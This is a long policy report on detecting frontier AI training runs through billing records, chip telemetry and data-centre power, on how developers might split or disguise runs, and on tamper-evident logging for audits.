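With 30,000 chips, the run would take about 96 days. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 needs a tenth as many chip-days, so the same cluster would finish it in under ten days.

The November 2026 licence requirement begins at 750 H100s, which at the same speed would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU threshold.

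The share of peak speed is the least certain figure in these estimates, because an invoice does not record it. A provider can still calculate the most computation a customer could have done by assuming that every chip ran at its peak. At 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 operations take at least 1.16 million chip-days. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for part of their training, so the minimum falls to about 580,000 chip-days. A customer that has used less than that cannot have reached 10^26 operations on those chips, so the provider can rule out nearly all its customers without measuring anything their machines did.

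For the few customers who remain, Heim and colleagues describe closer estimates of how much computation each one used. Accelerators contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed. Memory traffic, traffic between machines and power draw also indicate how heavily the chips were used. But even a perfect count gives only an upper limit on the computation used to train any one model. A customer that has used 2.9 million chip-days may have trained one very large model, trained forty smaller ones or run models to answer questions from the public.

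Network records can help providers judge which machines are working on the same training run. Two groups of machines that cannot exchange data inside the cluster are unlikely to be part of the same run. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, so they can check whether machines elsewhere might have taken part.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms by how ready they are for use. It places billing records and similar data in the top category, "currently deployable". Their main limitation is that each provider has records only of its own machines.

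### Why training leaves a pattern

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The chips pass a batch of text through the network (the forward pass), work backwards to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), exchange their results, and update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

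In a large run, thousands of chips go through this cycle in step. They stay busy at a fairly constant level for weeks and exchange a lot of data with one another at regular intervals, but little with the internet. During inference, the pattern of activity depends more on users, because requests arrive at irregular times, vary in length, and join or leave the batch that the chips are processing.

A provider cannot reliably recognise training from average measurements alone, such as how busy the chips are, because many inference jobs have similar averages. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the same range as for training. Training also takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same model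 and amount of text, but a provider that does not read customer content cannot use this difference because it does not know how much text the chips processed. A detector therefore has to use how the measurements change over time.

Engineers call this task workload classification. They collect telemetry, which is measurements of hardware as it runs, from jobs whose nature they know, and train a statistical model to sort new jobs into the same categories. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on a collection of more than 3,000 AI jobs from a research supercomputer at MIT. They doubt that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise anything. They add that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error could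 lead to a report to a regulator.

### The June 2026 telemetry experiment

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, tested a classifier against deliberately disguised workloads. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide through standard management software: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer. Taking these readings once a second does not measurably slow the customer's job. A more detailed method, which reads counters through a debugging tool, makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

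They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the H100, H200 and B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. The largest models they trained had 70 billion weights. In almost half the training runs, they altered the job to look like something other than training.

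The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. For each short stretch of readings, the software calculates 166 features, including averages, variability, and how regularly power or memory use rises and falls. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to some of these features and votes for "training" or "not training".

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows of readings from runs that were not in its training data. It recognised 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. A day contains 2,880 windows, so if errors were spread evenly, a non-training job would produce about 88 false flags a day. A provider would need a rule for combining windows into one decision about a job, and the published rates do not show how accurate that decision would be.

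The classifier also worked on chip models that were missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine chip models in turn, then tested the classifier on the missing model. Accuracy on undisguised jobs was at least 99 percent every time. If the classifier worked only on familiar chips, a provider could need months of labelled examples whenever it installed a new generation.

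Some ways of disguising training reduced the classifier's accuracy much more than others. Over five rounds, the experimenters invented disguises and retrained the classifier on them, producing 20 families of disguise in all. To simulate an evader using a new method, they tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of its training data. Accuracy averaged 92.2 percent across these tests. In the hardest round, where the evader knew how the previous classifier worked, accuracy averaged 87 percent for one family and 43 percent for the other. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier recognised that disguise every time.

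Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, especially when a job uses several chips. In those cases, detection never fell below 99.6 percent, even for unfamiliar disguises. This is encouraging because no frontier run fits on one chip. But they used at most eight chips in a single machine, whereas a frontier run connects thousands of machines over a network. They expect larger runs to be at least as distinctive because the chips must communicate so much, which is plausible but untested.

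Their 1,404 runs were also very short, taking about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average. A run of several months includes pauses for faults, saved checkpoints and changes of settings, which may make it easier or harder to recognise. The experiment covered only Nvidia chips. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, which report different measurements.

Reinforcement learning poses a further difficulty. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. California's SB 53 counts all of this computing towards its threshold, but a classifier might label most of it "not training". Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning in their list of training categories, so their accuracy figures do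 not measure how well a classifier would detect it.

The method also depends on readings that the customer has not falsified. A cloud provider that controls the operating system can take the readings itself, and the customer cannot easily change them. A customer that rents bare machines and installs its own operating system, or that owns the hardware, could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring would then require chips with tamper-resistant measurement and cryptographically signed readings. Such hardware is at an early stage. Ansari classes a related idea, tamper-resistant operation counters on the chip, as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for the chips to become widespread.

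The readings contain no code, text or model weights, so a provider can take them without opening customer content, but they could still reveal sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which researchers inferred a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Readings taken once a second are far coarser than those measurements, but Heim and colleagues also warn that some technical data could expose details of a customer's work.

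### Listening at the power meter

A landlord that supplies only space and power has no access to chip telemetry, but it can measure electricity use. The crudest check is total consumption. At 700 watts each, 30,000 H100s draw 21 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, or about 500,000 kilowatt-hours a day. BLOOM, a 2022 large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari. A frontier run is therefore easy to notice, but climate simulations and large inference services also use a lot of power.

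Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular cycle that training produces in the power supply of a whole facility. Power use is high while the chips calculate and falls by roughly 30 percent while they exchange results. In their model of training, this cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. Inference also makes power use fluctuate, but not in a regular cycle.

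The beat of a real training run drifts in frequency because one slow or overheated chip can delay all the others, so a test that looks for a single fixed frequency fails. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

1. Software cuts five minutes of meter readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, it calculates how strongly the power rises and falls at each frequency, compared with the typical strength in that piece.
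3. It searches for a path through the pieces that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about.
4. It scores the best path and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The score can be written as:

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

The penalty prevents random fluctuations from being mistaken for a signal. Noise may be strong at one frequency now and at another eight seconds later, but the penalty applies to any path that jumps between them.

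Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated power traces. The main load was a large training run in half of the traces and inference in the other half. All the traces also included several small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, as a real data centre might. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of the traces without a large run caused an alarm, the method detected at least 96 percent of the large runs, and all of them when the beat drifted only moderately. A simpler fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift.

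The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. An ordinary billing meter, which typically records a total every 15 or 30 minutes, would be far too slow. Two readings a second would normally be too few to follow a beat of 1.5 cycles a second, but the faster beats appear in the data as false slower ones, which the software detects. A meter that filters out these false signals would need to take about 3.4 readings a second, which is still easy for industrial equipment.

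The 1 percent false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window. A day has 288 windows, so a facility that did what it had declared would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a method that combines the windows into a running judgement about the whole facility, meant to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 0.1 percent. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, this method raised three false alarms.

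Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since published some, but only for their own simulation of a data centre. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but devised the simulated inference from descriptions of how such services work and did not check it against real power traces. If power use during real inference is more periodic than in the simulation, there will be more false positives.

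They give two reasons to expect this: servers that process large batches of documents may repeat the same steps in a regular cycle, and a chip's own power controls can oscillate. In a separate test with more elaborate detectors, they tried several workloads that were not training but had a similar cycle, including a non-AI program and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. The detectors labelled at least 97 percent of these traces as training. The meter detects a regular cycle of the right speed, so an operator would need to learn which of its tenants' ordinary activities have one.

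The study is also narrower than a landlord might want, because it tests only whether a facility that has declared inference is really running a large training job. A tenant that is openly fine-tuning models would produce a similar beat in its power use, and the beat alone does not reveal how many operations a run has used. Some data centres also install equipment to smooth their power use for the benefit of the grid, which could weaken or remove the signal. The meter would then have to be installed closer to the chips, where a landlord may have no right to put it.

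### What hiding a run would cost

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding a training run from the meter, at 46 settings in all. Their method still detected at least 95 percent of five-minute windows at 43 of these settings. The most effective disguise they found, a variant they tested separately, reduced detection to 27 percent of windows.

A run that lasts for months has to stay hidden in many measurement windows, which gives the operator of the meter many chances to detect it. With the combined test, 44 percent of the runs using this disguise set off the alarm within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13 percent would probably have stayed hidden even with more time, because their windows looked too much like ordinary inference for the evidence to build up. If the simulation is right, a developer whose run happened to have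 a suitable rhythm could conceal it for months.

The disguise makes training progress less for the same amount of computing, although the chips run no slower. In small experiments, the developer needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after adjusting its training settings. If the 93 percent figure held at frontier scale, a run that would have taken 2.9 million chip-days would need another 2.7 million, which would cost about $129 million at the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. The extra chip-days would also appear in the billing records, making a run hidden from the power meter easier to notice there.

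It is uncertain whether the penalty holds at that scale. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a model with 30 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and they may have missed disguises with a smaller penalty. They also cite measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp, who tried four ways of hiding training from a sensitive probe on a single H200 and found that they reduced the chip's output by between 28 and 69 percent. Rahman and Tajdari argue that evading their telemetry classifier would be uneconomic at frontier scale too, but they did not measure the penalty. A company competing to release a product would probably not accept such losses, but a government with a secret project might.

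In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which considers verification by governments, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that it would be difficult to classify work from measurements such as power use. They thought it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the measurements each declared job produces on that hardware. A commercial provider usually faces weaker opponents than a government does, but it has no such access.

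### How good is the evidence?

The published results are difficult to compare because they come from different kinds of test and refer to different units.

| | Billing records | Chip telemetry | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Existing commercial records and arithmetic | Laboratory runs on up to eight chips | Simulated power traces |
| Unit of each result | A customer's total use over any period | 30 seconds of readings | Five minutes of readings |
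| Main result | An upper limit on operations | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms |
| Result against the hardest disguise | Disguise does not reduce the total | 43% accuracy | 27% detection per window; 87% after a day, with a 0.1% false-alarm limit |
| Main uncertainty | Share of peak speed achieved | Large clusters and other makes of chip | Real inference loads |

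Evidence from working data centres shows only that the signals exist. Heim and colleagues found that providers often already collect this kind of technical data. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud which found that power patterns differ systematically between training and inference. Neither source measured how often a detector would be wrong about real customers. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI write in *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) that the feasibility of cloud-level governance "has yet to be investigated in depth".

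### Why rare events produce many false alarms

An apparently low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when the thing being sought is rare. As an illustration, suppose that a large provider runs 10,000 big jobs in a year and 20 of them are frontier training runs. It has a detector that makes one decision about each job, finds 96 percent of the real runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

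true alerts = 20 × 0.96 ≈ 19

false alerts = 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about one alert in six would be correct. If the provider reported every alert to a regulator, it would wrongly report about 100 jobs to catch 19 frontier-scale runs.

The numbers of jobs are invented. The two rates come from the power study, where they apply to a five-minute window at a whole facility, not to a customer's job. At these rates, if the provider checked each job every five minutes and raised an alarm whenever one window crossed the threshold, about 94 percent of innocent jobs would set off at least one alarm in a day, assuming the windows were independent.

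Combining the windows helps. With a false-alarm limit of 0.1 percent per job over a day, the provider would flag about 10 innocent jobs and still find about 17 of the 20 runs, even if all of them used the most effective disguise in the power study. These results assume that errors are mostly random. An innocent job that happens to have the rhythm of training will look suspicious in every window, so monitoring it for longer will make a false alarm more likely.

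Screening by size is more effective and uses the most reliable data. Suppose billing records show that only 100 of the 10,000 jobs, including the 20 real runs, used enough chip-hours to reach the threshold. The detector can then raise false alerts only on the other 80 jobs, and a 1 percent error rate produces about one. A provider should therefore check chip-hours first and classify only the jobs that reach the threshold.

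### From an alert to an answer

Heim and colleagues outline roughly this procedure. The provider lists its hardware configurations that could train a frontier model efficiently; there may be only a few. It gathers labelled examples of different jobs on each configuration and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. It then asks every customer on that hardware to declare what it is running and compares the declaration with the measurements. If the result is unclear, the provider investigates further.

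The customer's declaration makes the task much easier. If a customer says it is training a 10^26-operation model, the provider needs only to check that the size is about right. A classifier is useful mainly for customers who have used enough computing for a frontier run but say they did something else with it. An alert about one of these customers is a reason to ask questions, but on the present evidence it would not be enough to justify an accusation.

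Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter form of accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, an inspector verifies as many of the entries as possible, and the data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. For example, if a customer used 3 million H100 chip-days and could demonstrate that 2.6 million went into inference, the remaining 400,000 would be less than the minimum of 580,000 needed for a run of 10^26 operations. The provider would not have to classify the remainder. The entries are difficult to verify, however. One method that Scher and Thiergart suggest is to repeat some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but that requires the customer's code and data.

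They also suggest making large training runs impractical on machines rented for inference. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data during training, whereas a chatbot's answers contain very little. A provider could therefore let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large run. This needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to code, although customers would lose some of the flexibility they rent cloud machines for.

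### Dangerous capabilities without a large run

Goemans and colleagues argue that the size of a training run is becoming a less reliable proxy for danger. A developer can improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each question, connecting it to software tools, or giving it specialised data. They cite a model with only 4 billion weights that matched larger reasoning models after researchers found a better way to use extra computing while it answered questions. This involved no frontier-scale training run that a provider could have detected.

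They accept that the underlying model still limits what such improvements can achieve, so large runs remain worth detecting. But to find dangerous uses of existing models, a provider would also have to monitor inference. Goemans and colleagues consider monitoring for unusual surges in inference, such as when someone uses a model to search large amounts of code for security flaws. They are unsure whether such surges would stand out from ordinary business use, and a provider that looked at the content to find out would be reading customer data, which these methods are meant to avoid.

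## What if a run is spread over several providers, or the developer owns the hardware?

A provider can recognise a large training run from chip-hours and telemetry only if most of the run takes place on its machines. If a developer divides the run among five providers, each may see a job too small to report. If the developer owns the data centre, no outside company has records to compare with what the developer reports.

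### Adding up the parts of a divided run

Researchers call splitting a run to stay below a threshold "compute structuring". A developer might train a model with one provider for a few weeks, then continue from the checkpoint with another. It might also train copies of the model with several providers at once and combine the results at intervals. Heim and colleagues expect little difficulty in detecting a split run if all the machines belong to one provider, because it has records from all its sites. If the run is spread over several providers, none of them can see the total compute used.

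Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that pooled reports would expose both kinds of split. Their scheme was first presented in 2025.

1. Each provider verifies its customers' identities and records how much computation each job uses, how fast it runs and how much data the machines exchange.
2. The provider labels a job "training" if the customer says it is training, or if all three measurements exceed set limits. If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training".
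3. The provider reports these jobs to a central body, using a customer identifier in place of a name.
4. The central body adds together a customer's consecutive jobs. It also adds simultaneous jobs if they exchange more than a certain amount of data.
5. If the combined computation or speed is too high, an inspector looks into it.

The limit for labelling a single job has to be far below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24. If a developer split a 10^26-operation run equally among five providers, each would see 2 × 10^25 operations, which is well under the legal threshold but 20 times the labelling limit. The central body would receive five reports and could add them up.

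Splitting a run does not reduce the computation it needs, and adding fake activity to disguise it increases the total. The limit on speed addresses developers who try to keep their computing use small by training slowly. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that a run below the limit takes at least three years, compared with about 100 days for a typical frontier run. The model would be out of date before training finished.

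### Where pooling could fail

The scheme depends on every provider labelling its own jobs reliably. Rahman and Tajdari say the defence "collapses" if customers can pass off training as something else, and their own classifier was only 43 percent accurate against the hardest disguise it had not seen before. Seferis and Fist reply in effect that providers don't need to be precise, because they can label every doubtful job "potentially training" and let inspectors check it. They consider false alarms tolerable because few companies can pay for a frontier run.

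That reply is weaker than it looks, because the labelling limit is a hundred times below the frontier. At the speed assumed earlier, about 290 H100s reach 10^24 operations in 100 days, for around $1.4 million at the illustrative rental price. Many companies that only run chatbots would reach that limit. The central body could ignore customers whose pooled total stays far below 10^26, but it would still have to find out which of the largest customers' jobs were training.

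It would also need to know that five accounts belong to one customer. Egan and Heim expect each provider to spot a single entity posing as several customers, as providers already do to enforce their terms of service. A developer that used a different shell company with each provider would keep its usage from being added together unless the customer checks traced all five companies to the same owner.

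Seferis and Fist identify a failure that better records would not fix. The central body would have no reason to add sites' jobs together if the sites could train parts of a model while exchanging almost no data. They thought this unlikely at frontier scale. One reason was that the experiments they knew of had used only four sites with eight chips each, for models of up to a billion weights, but much larger experiments have followed.

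Heim and colleagues warn that providers who pool details of their customers' training runs may also reveal commercial secrets and break competition law. Reporting to a public body would avoid direct exchanges between rivals, but no such body exists. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The November export rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, but not across unconnected operators.

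### How banks treat split payments

American banks face the same problem with cash. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, so some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report. To counter this, the law requires every bank to add up the cash transactions that it knows one person made in a day, and to report to the same Treasury bureau. It also makes splitting transactions to avoid a report a crime, even if the money was earned legally.

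Computing has no equivalent of the Treasury bureau, and California's SB 53 doesn't make it an offence to split a run. Such an offence is less necessary for developers, because the law's threshold counts all the computation that went into a model, wherever it took place. A duty on providers is easier to escape by splitting a run. The cluster clause in SB 1047 applied to an operator whose customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, so if five operators had each handled a fifth of a run, none might have had a duty to ask questions.

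Five deposits of $9,000 add up to $45,000 whatever the customer intends, but five jobs of 2 × 10^25 operations may train one large model or five unrelated smaller ones. A pooled total is therefore a reason to investigate, but would not by itself prove that anyone had crossed the threshold.

### Training at hundreds of small sites

A developer might also avoid cloud providers and spread its own chips over many small sites. Rahman simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026). He tested the strictest proposal he could find, a 2025 draft international agreement that would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In the simulation, the developer keeps every site below that limit, connects the sites over ordinary 100-megabit internet and trains for up to two years.

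In low-communication training, the sites do not exchange results after every step. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them. This greatly reduces the traffic, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman accounts for the two losses separately:

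effective operations = operations performed × training efficiency

quality-equivalent operations = effective operations × penalty for an unsuitable model size

The second figure is the computation that an efficient run in a single data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

| Scale of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Effective operations | Quality-equivalent operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
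| EU threshold | 34 | $31 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024 | 625 | $441 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| California threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The costs include chips, servers and networking, but not buildings, electricity or staff. At the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, only about 15 percent of the computation counts as effective.

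Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware below every proposed registration limit. He considers the extra cost unattractive today, but thinks developers might accept it if regulation became a serious obstacle.

The table is somewhat reassuring about the largest runs. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model about as good as an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations could produce. Renting enough H100s for that efficient run would cost roughly $29 million at $2 per chip-hour. The first figure is a purchase cost and the second a rental cost, but the first is more than 100 times larger. However, Rahman considers his quality penalty too harsh for moderate over-training, which developers often choose anyway because smaller models are cheaper to run. The lowest legal threshold in the table, the EU's, is more worrying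 because many organisations could afford the $31 million needed to pass it unnoticed.

These figures are long extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, had 72.7 billion weights and used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about an eightieth of the computation behind Llama 3.1-405B. Rahman estimates the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text to train on, that no site reports late, and that the developer will wait two years, although he finds that six months would be enough to pass the thresholds.

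Connecting sites has proved difficult even for a company that owns all of them. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it linked its Colossus 1 data centre to its others. The simulation uses methods designed for slow connections and mixed hardware, so these problems do not refute it, but they are a reason to treat the simulated costs as optimistic.

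### Finding the chips, the money and the staff

Customer checks and chip telemetry at cloud providers would not cover a developer that uses only its own hardware. Rahman rates six other countermeasures, based on his own judgement rather than on tests.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
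| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration limit on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A chip register suits this problem because distributed training needs more chips than training in one place, and each missing chip is a clue. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Location checks would measure how long a chip takes to respond to a server in a known place, which limits how far away the chip can be because signals cannot travel faster than light. But Rahman notes that many chips already in use lack the firmware for this and would stay outside the system until they wear out.

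Whistleblowers matter because a run spread over hundreds of sites needs many more installers and technicians than a run in one building, and any of them could report it. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. By his account, the Senate has passed a bill to do the same for violations of chip export controls.

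Existing definitions measure a cluster only by its speed. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory, so a site can stay under a speed limit and still hold a large model. Rahman would therefore also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

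Ordinary financial investigation would help too. A private company that buys $441 million of AI hardware leaves invoices, loan documents and customs records, and Rahman compares searching for such purchases to how bank regulators uncover split payments. A government funding its own secret project could hide its purchases more easily.

### When the provider is the developer, an investor or a rival

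Some leading developers train without an independent provider because they own their machines, and concealment is not the usual reason for doing so. Google trains its Gemini models on accelerators it designed, in its own data centres. SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, owns the Colossus data centres and rents capacity in them to a competitor, Anthropic.

Anthropic, which filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, rents computing power from companies that have other interests in it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon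 by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029. The SpaceX payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* also reports deals with two specialist cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale. That makes at least six suppliers for one developer, which casts doubt on Seferis and Fist's assumption that fewer than ten companies worldwide can host frontier training. It is not clear from the deals where Anthropic trains its models, since much of the capacity will run finished models for users.

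OpenAI falls in between. It uses machines that Oracle runs at Abilene, and Microsoft, one of its largest investors, supplied much of its earlier computing.

These ties give providers conflicting incentives. A provider that reports a suspicious run may lose billions of dollars in rent, and if it is also an investor, its shares may fall in value. A provider that competes with its customer has a reason to report, because a report could delay the rival's model. It might also learn about the rival's plans from the measurements it takes for the regulator. A rule that leaves the provider little discretion, such as an automatic report above a fixed number of chip-hours, would reduce the effect of both incentives.

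If the developer owns the hardware, there may be no invoice, and the same managers control the machines, the measurements and the report. The EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers' own figures for training computation, and Ansari finds that none has an independent technical way to verify them. Developers can make honest mistakes, for example about which experiments to count towards a model. They also have a motive to choose the lower figure, because crossing a threshold brings new duties. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of a frontier run.

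### Checks that do not rely on the developer's word

Company accounts are one outside source of evidence, but for the largest developers they are too coarse to reveal a single training run. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for more than 60 runs of 10^26 operations. Spending on this scale can't rule out any particular run, though it would contradict an unknown company's claim to have no AI business.

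A developer could not edit readings from a power meter owned by the utility or a regulator. People already expect a well-known developer to be training models, so meters would be more useful at a site it has declared to be for inference only.

A chip register would set an upper limit on how much computation a developer could have done. Ansari thinks one is possible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023. But a developer with 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations about once a month, so the register would mostly confirm that such a developer needs closer attention.

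Inspectors could check that the registered chips are where the owner says. Ansari agrees with Scher and Thiergart that such visits need no new technology, although they take a lot of labour and leave the chips unchecked between visits. In a more ambitious scheme, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a random sample of chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proves that a developer could not lower its chance of being caught by using more chips for less time each. The number of snapshots depends on total chip-time, and spreading them over more chips makes a random sample more likely to include one. No chips in service have such firmware, so for now the proof applies only to a proposed design.

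Auditors could find what meters and registers miss, because they can ask for the developer's job records and interview its staff. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Anthropic has committed to letting evaluators from outside organisations work inside the company, according to thezvi's commentary on its prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Under either arrangement, the checkers' independence is in question if the developer chooses and pays them. Ansari also cites a framework for AI audits. Its highest level is meant to detect active deception through surprise inspections and destructive testing of sample chips, but the framework's designers say this is not yet feasible.

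*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that governments could probably verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install special-purpose monitoring hardware. Until then, the most practical substitute for an independent provider seems to be a register combined with inspections and an auditor's access to job records. The register shows how many chip-hours the developer had, and the auditor can ask the developer to account for them. This works only if the developer has kept records detailed enough to check and cannot secretly change them before the audit.

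## What should be logged, for how long, and who may see it?

Auditors and investigators use logs to answer questions that arise later, such as who ran a cluster in March and how many of its chips were in use. Compute providers already keep many of these records, but for varying lengths of time and often in a form that their own staff or the customer could change.

### Four kinds of record

| Record | Who usually holds it now | What a duty would add |
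|---|---|---|
| Customer identity: legal name, owners, contacts, payment | Cloud provider or reseller for its account holders; landlord for its tenants | Verified ownership, and the old details after a change |
| Administrative actions: who started, resized or stopped a cluster | Cloud provider | A minimum retention period and a copy the customer cannot delete |
| Resource use: chip-hours, network traffic, chip readings | Cloud provider; on bare machines, sometimes only the customer | The measurements behind the invoice |
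| Physical access and power: entry badges, deliveries, meter readings | Data-centre operator | Finer power readings and a list of equipment by serial number |

The large clouds record administrative actions automatically. Amazon Web Services' CloudTrail lets customers look up the last 90 days of these actions by default, and Microsoft Azure also keeps its equivalent log for 90 days. Google Cloud keeps its log for 400 days and does not let customers switch it off. Customers can arrange to store copies for longer. These periods suit a customer who wants to know why a machine disappeared last week better than they suit an investigator. With 90-day retention, entries from the first day of a 90-day training run are about to expire on its last day.

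Administrative logs cover commands to the cloud's own control software, such as an order for 2,000 more machines. They do not normally cover what the customer does inside the machines. A developer that rents a cluster for a year and schedules its own jobs may therefore start a new training run without creating an administrative log entry, and the provider would have to infer the start from resource use. The provider also has the least reason to keep the chip readings that would help, since they are of little use for maintenance once a faulty chip has been replaced.

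Physical records matter most where the tenant owns the servers. Malaysia's trade minister has acknowledged that some companies rented data-centre space there to import chips legally and then shipped them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The import papers would have looked normal, but a landlord that logged equipment by serial number as it arrived and left could have shown that the chips had left the site.

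### Making a log hard to alter

Suppose a customer expands its cluster. A useful entry might contain:

- entry number: 4,182
- time: 3 November 2026, 14:05:20 UTC
- account: C-0917 (a code, with the customer's name in a separate file)
- action: increase cluster from 4,000 to 20,000 chips
- requested by: administrator 12, with the internet address used
- result: completed
- hash of entry 4,181
- hash of this entry

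A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of text. With SHA-256, a common method, it is 32 bytes long however long the text is. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

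If someone later changes "20,000" to "2,000", the hash of entry 4,182 no longer matches its contents. Recalculating that hash does not hide the change, because entry 4,183 still contains the old hash. The forger has to recalculate the hash of every later entry as well.

An administrator who controls the whole log could do that in seconds, so the chain needs two further protections. The machines that produce the entries should send them to a separate store, outside the customer's control, that accepts additions but no edits or deletions. The provider should also send the latest hash at regular intervals, perhaps once a day, to an outside party, such as a regulator or a commercial time-stamping service, which signs it together with the date. After that, any change to the entries it covers would produce a hash that doesn't match the signed one. The hash is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about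 the customer.

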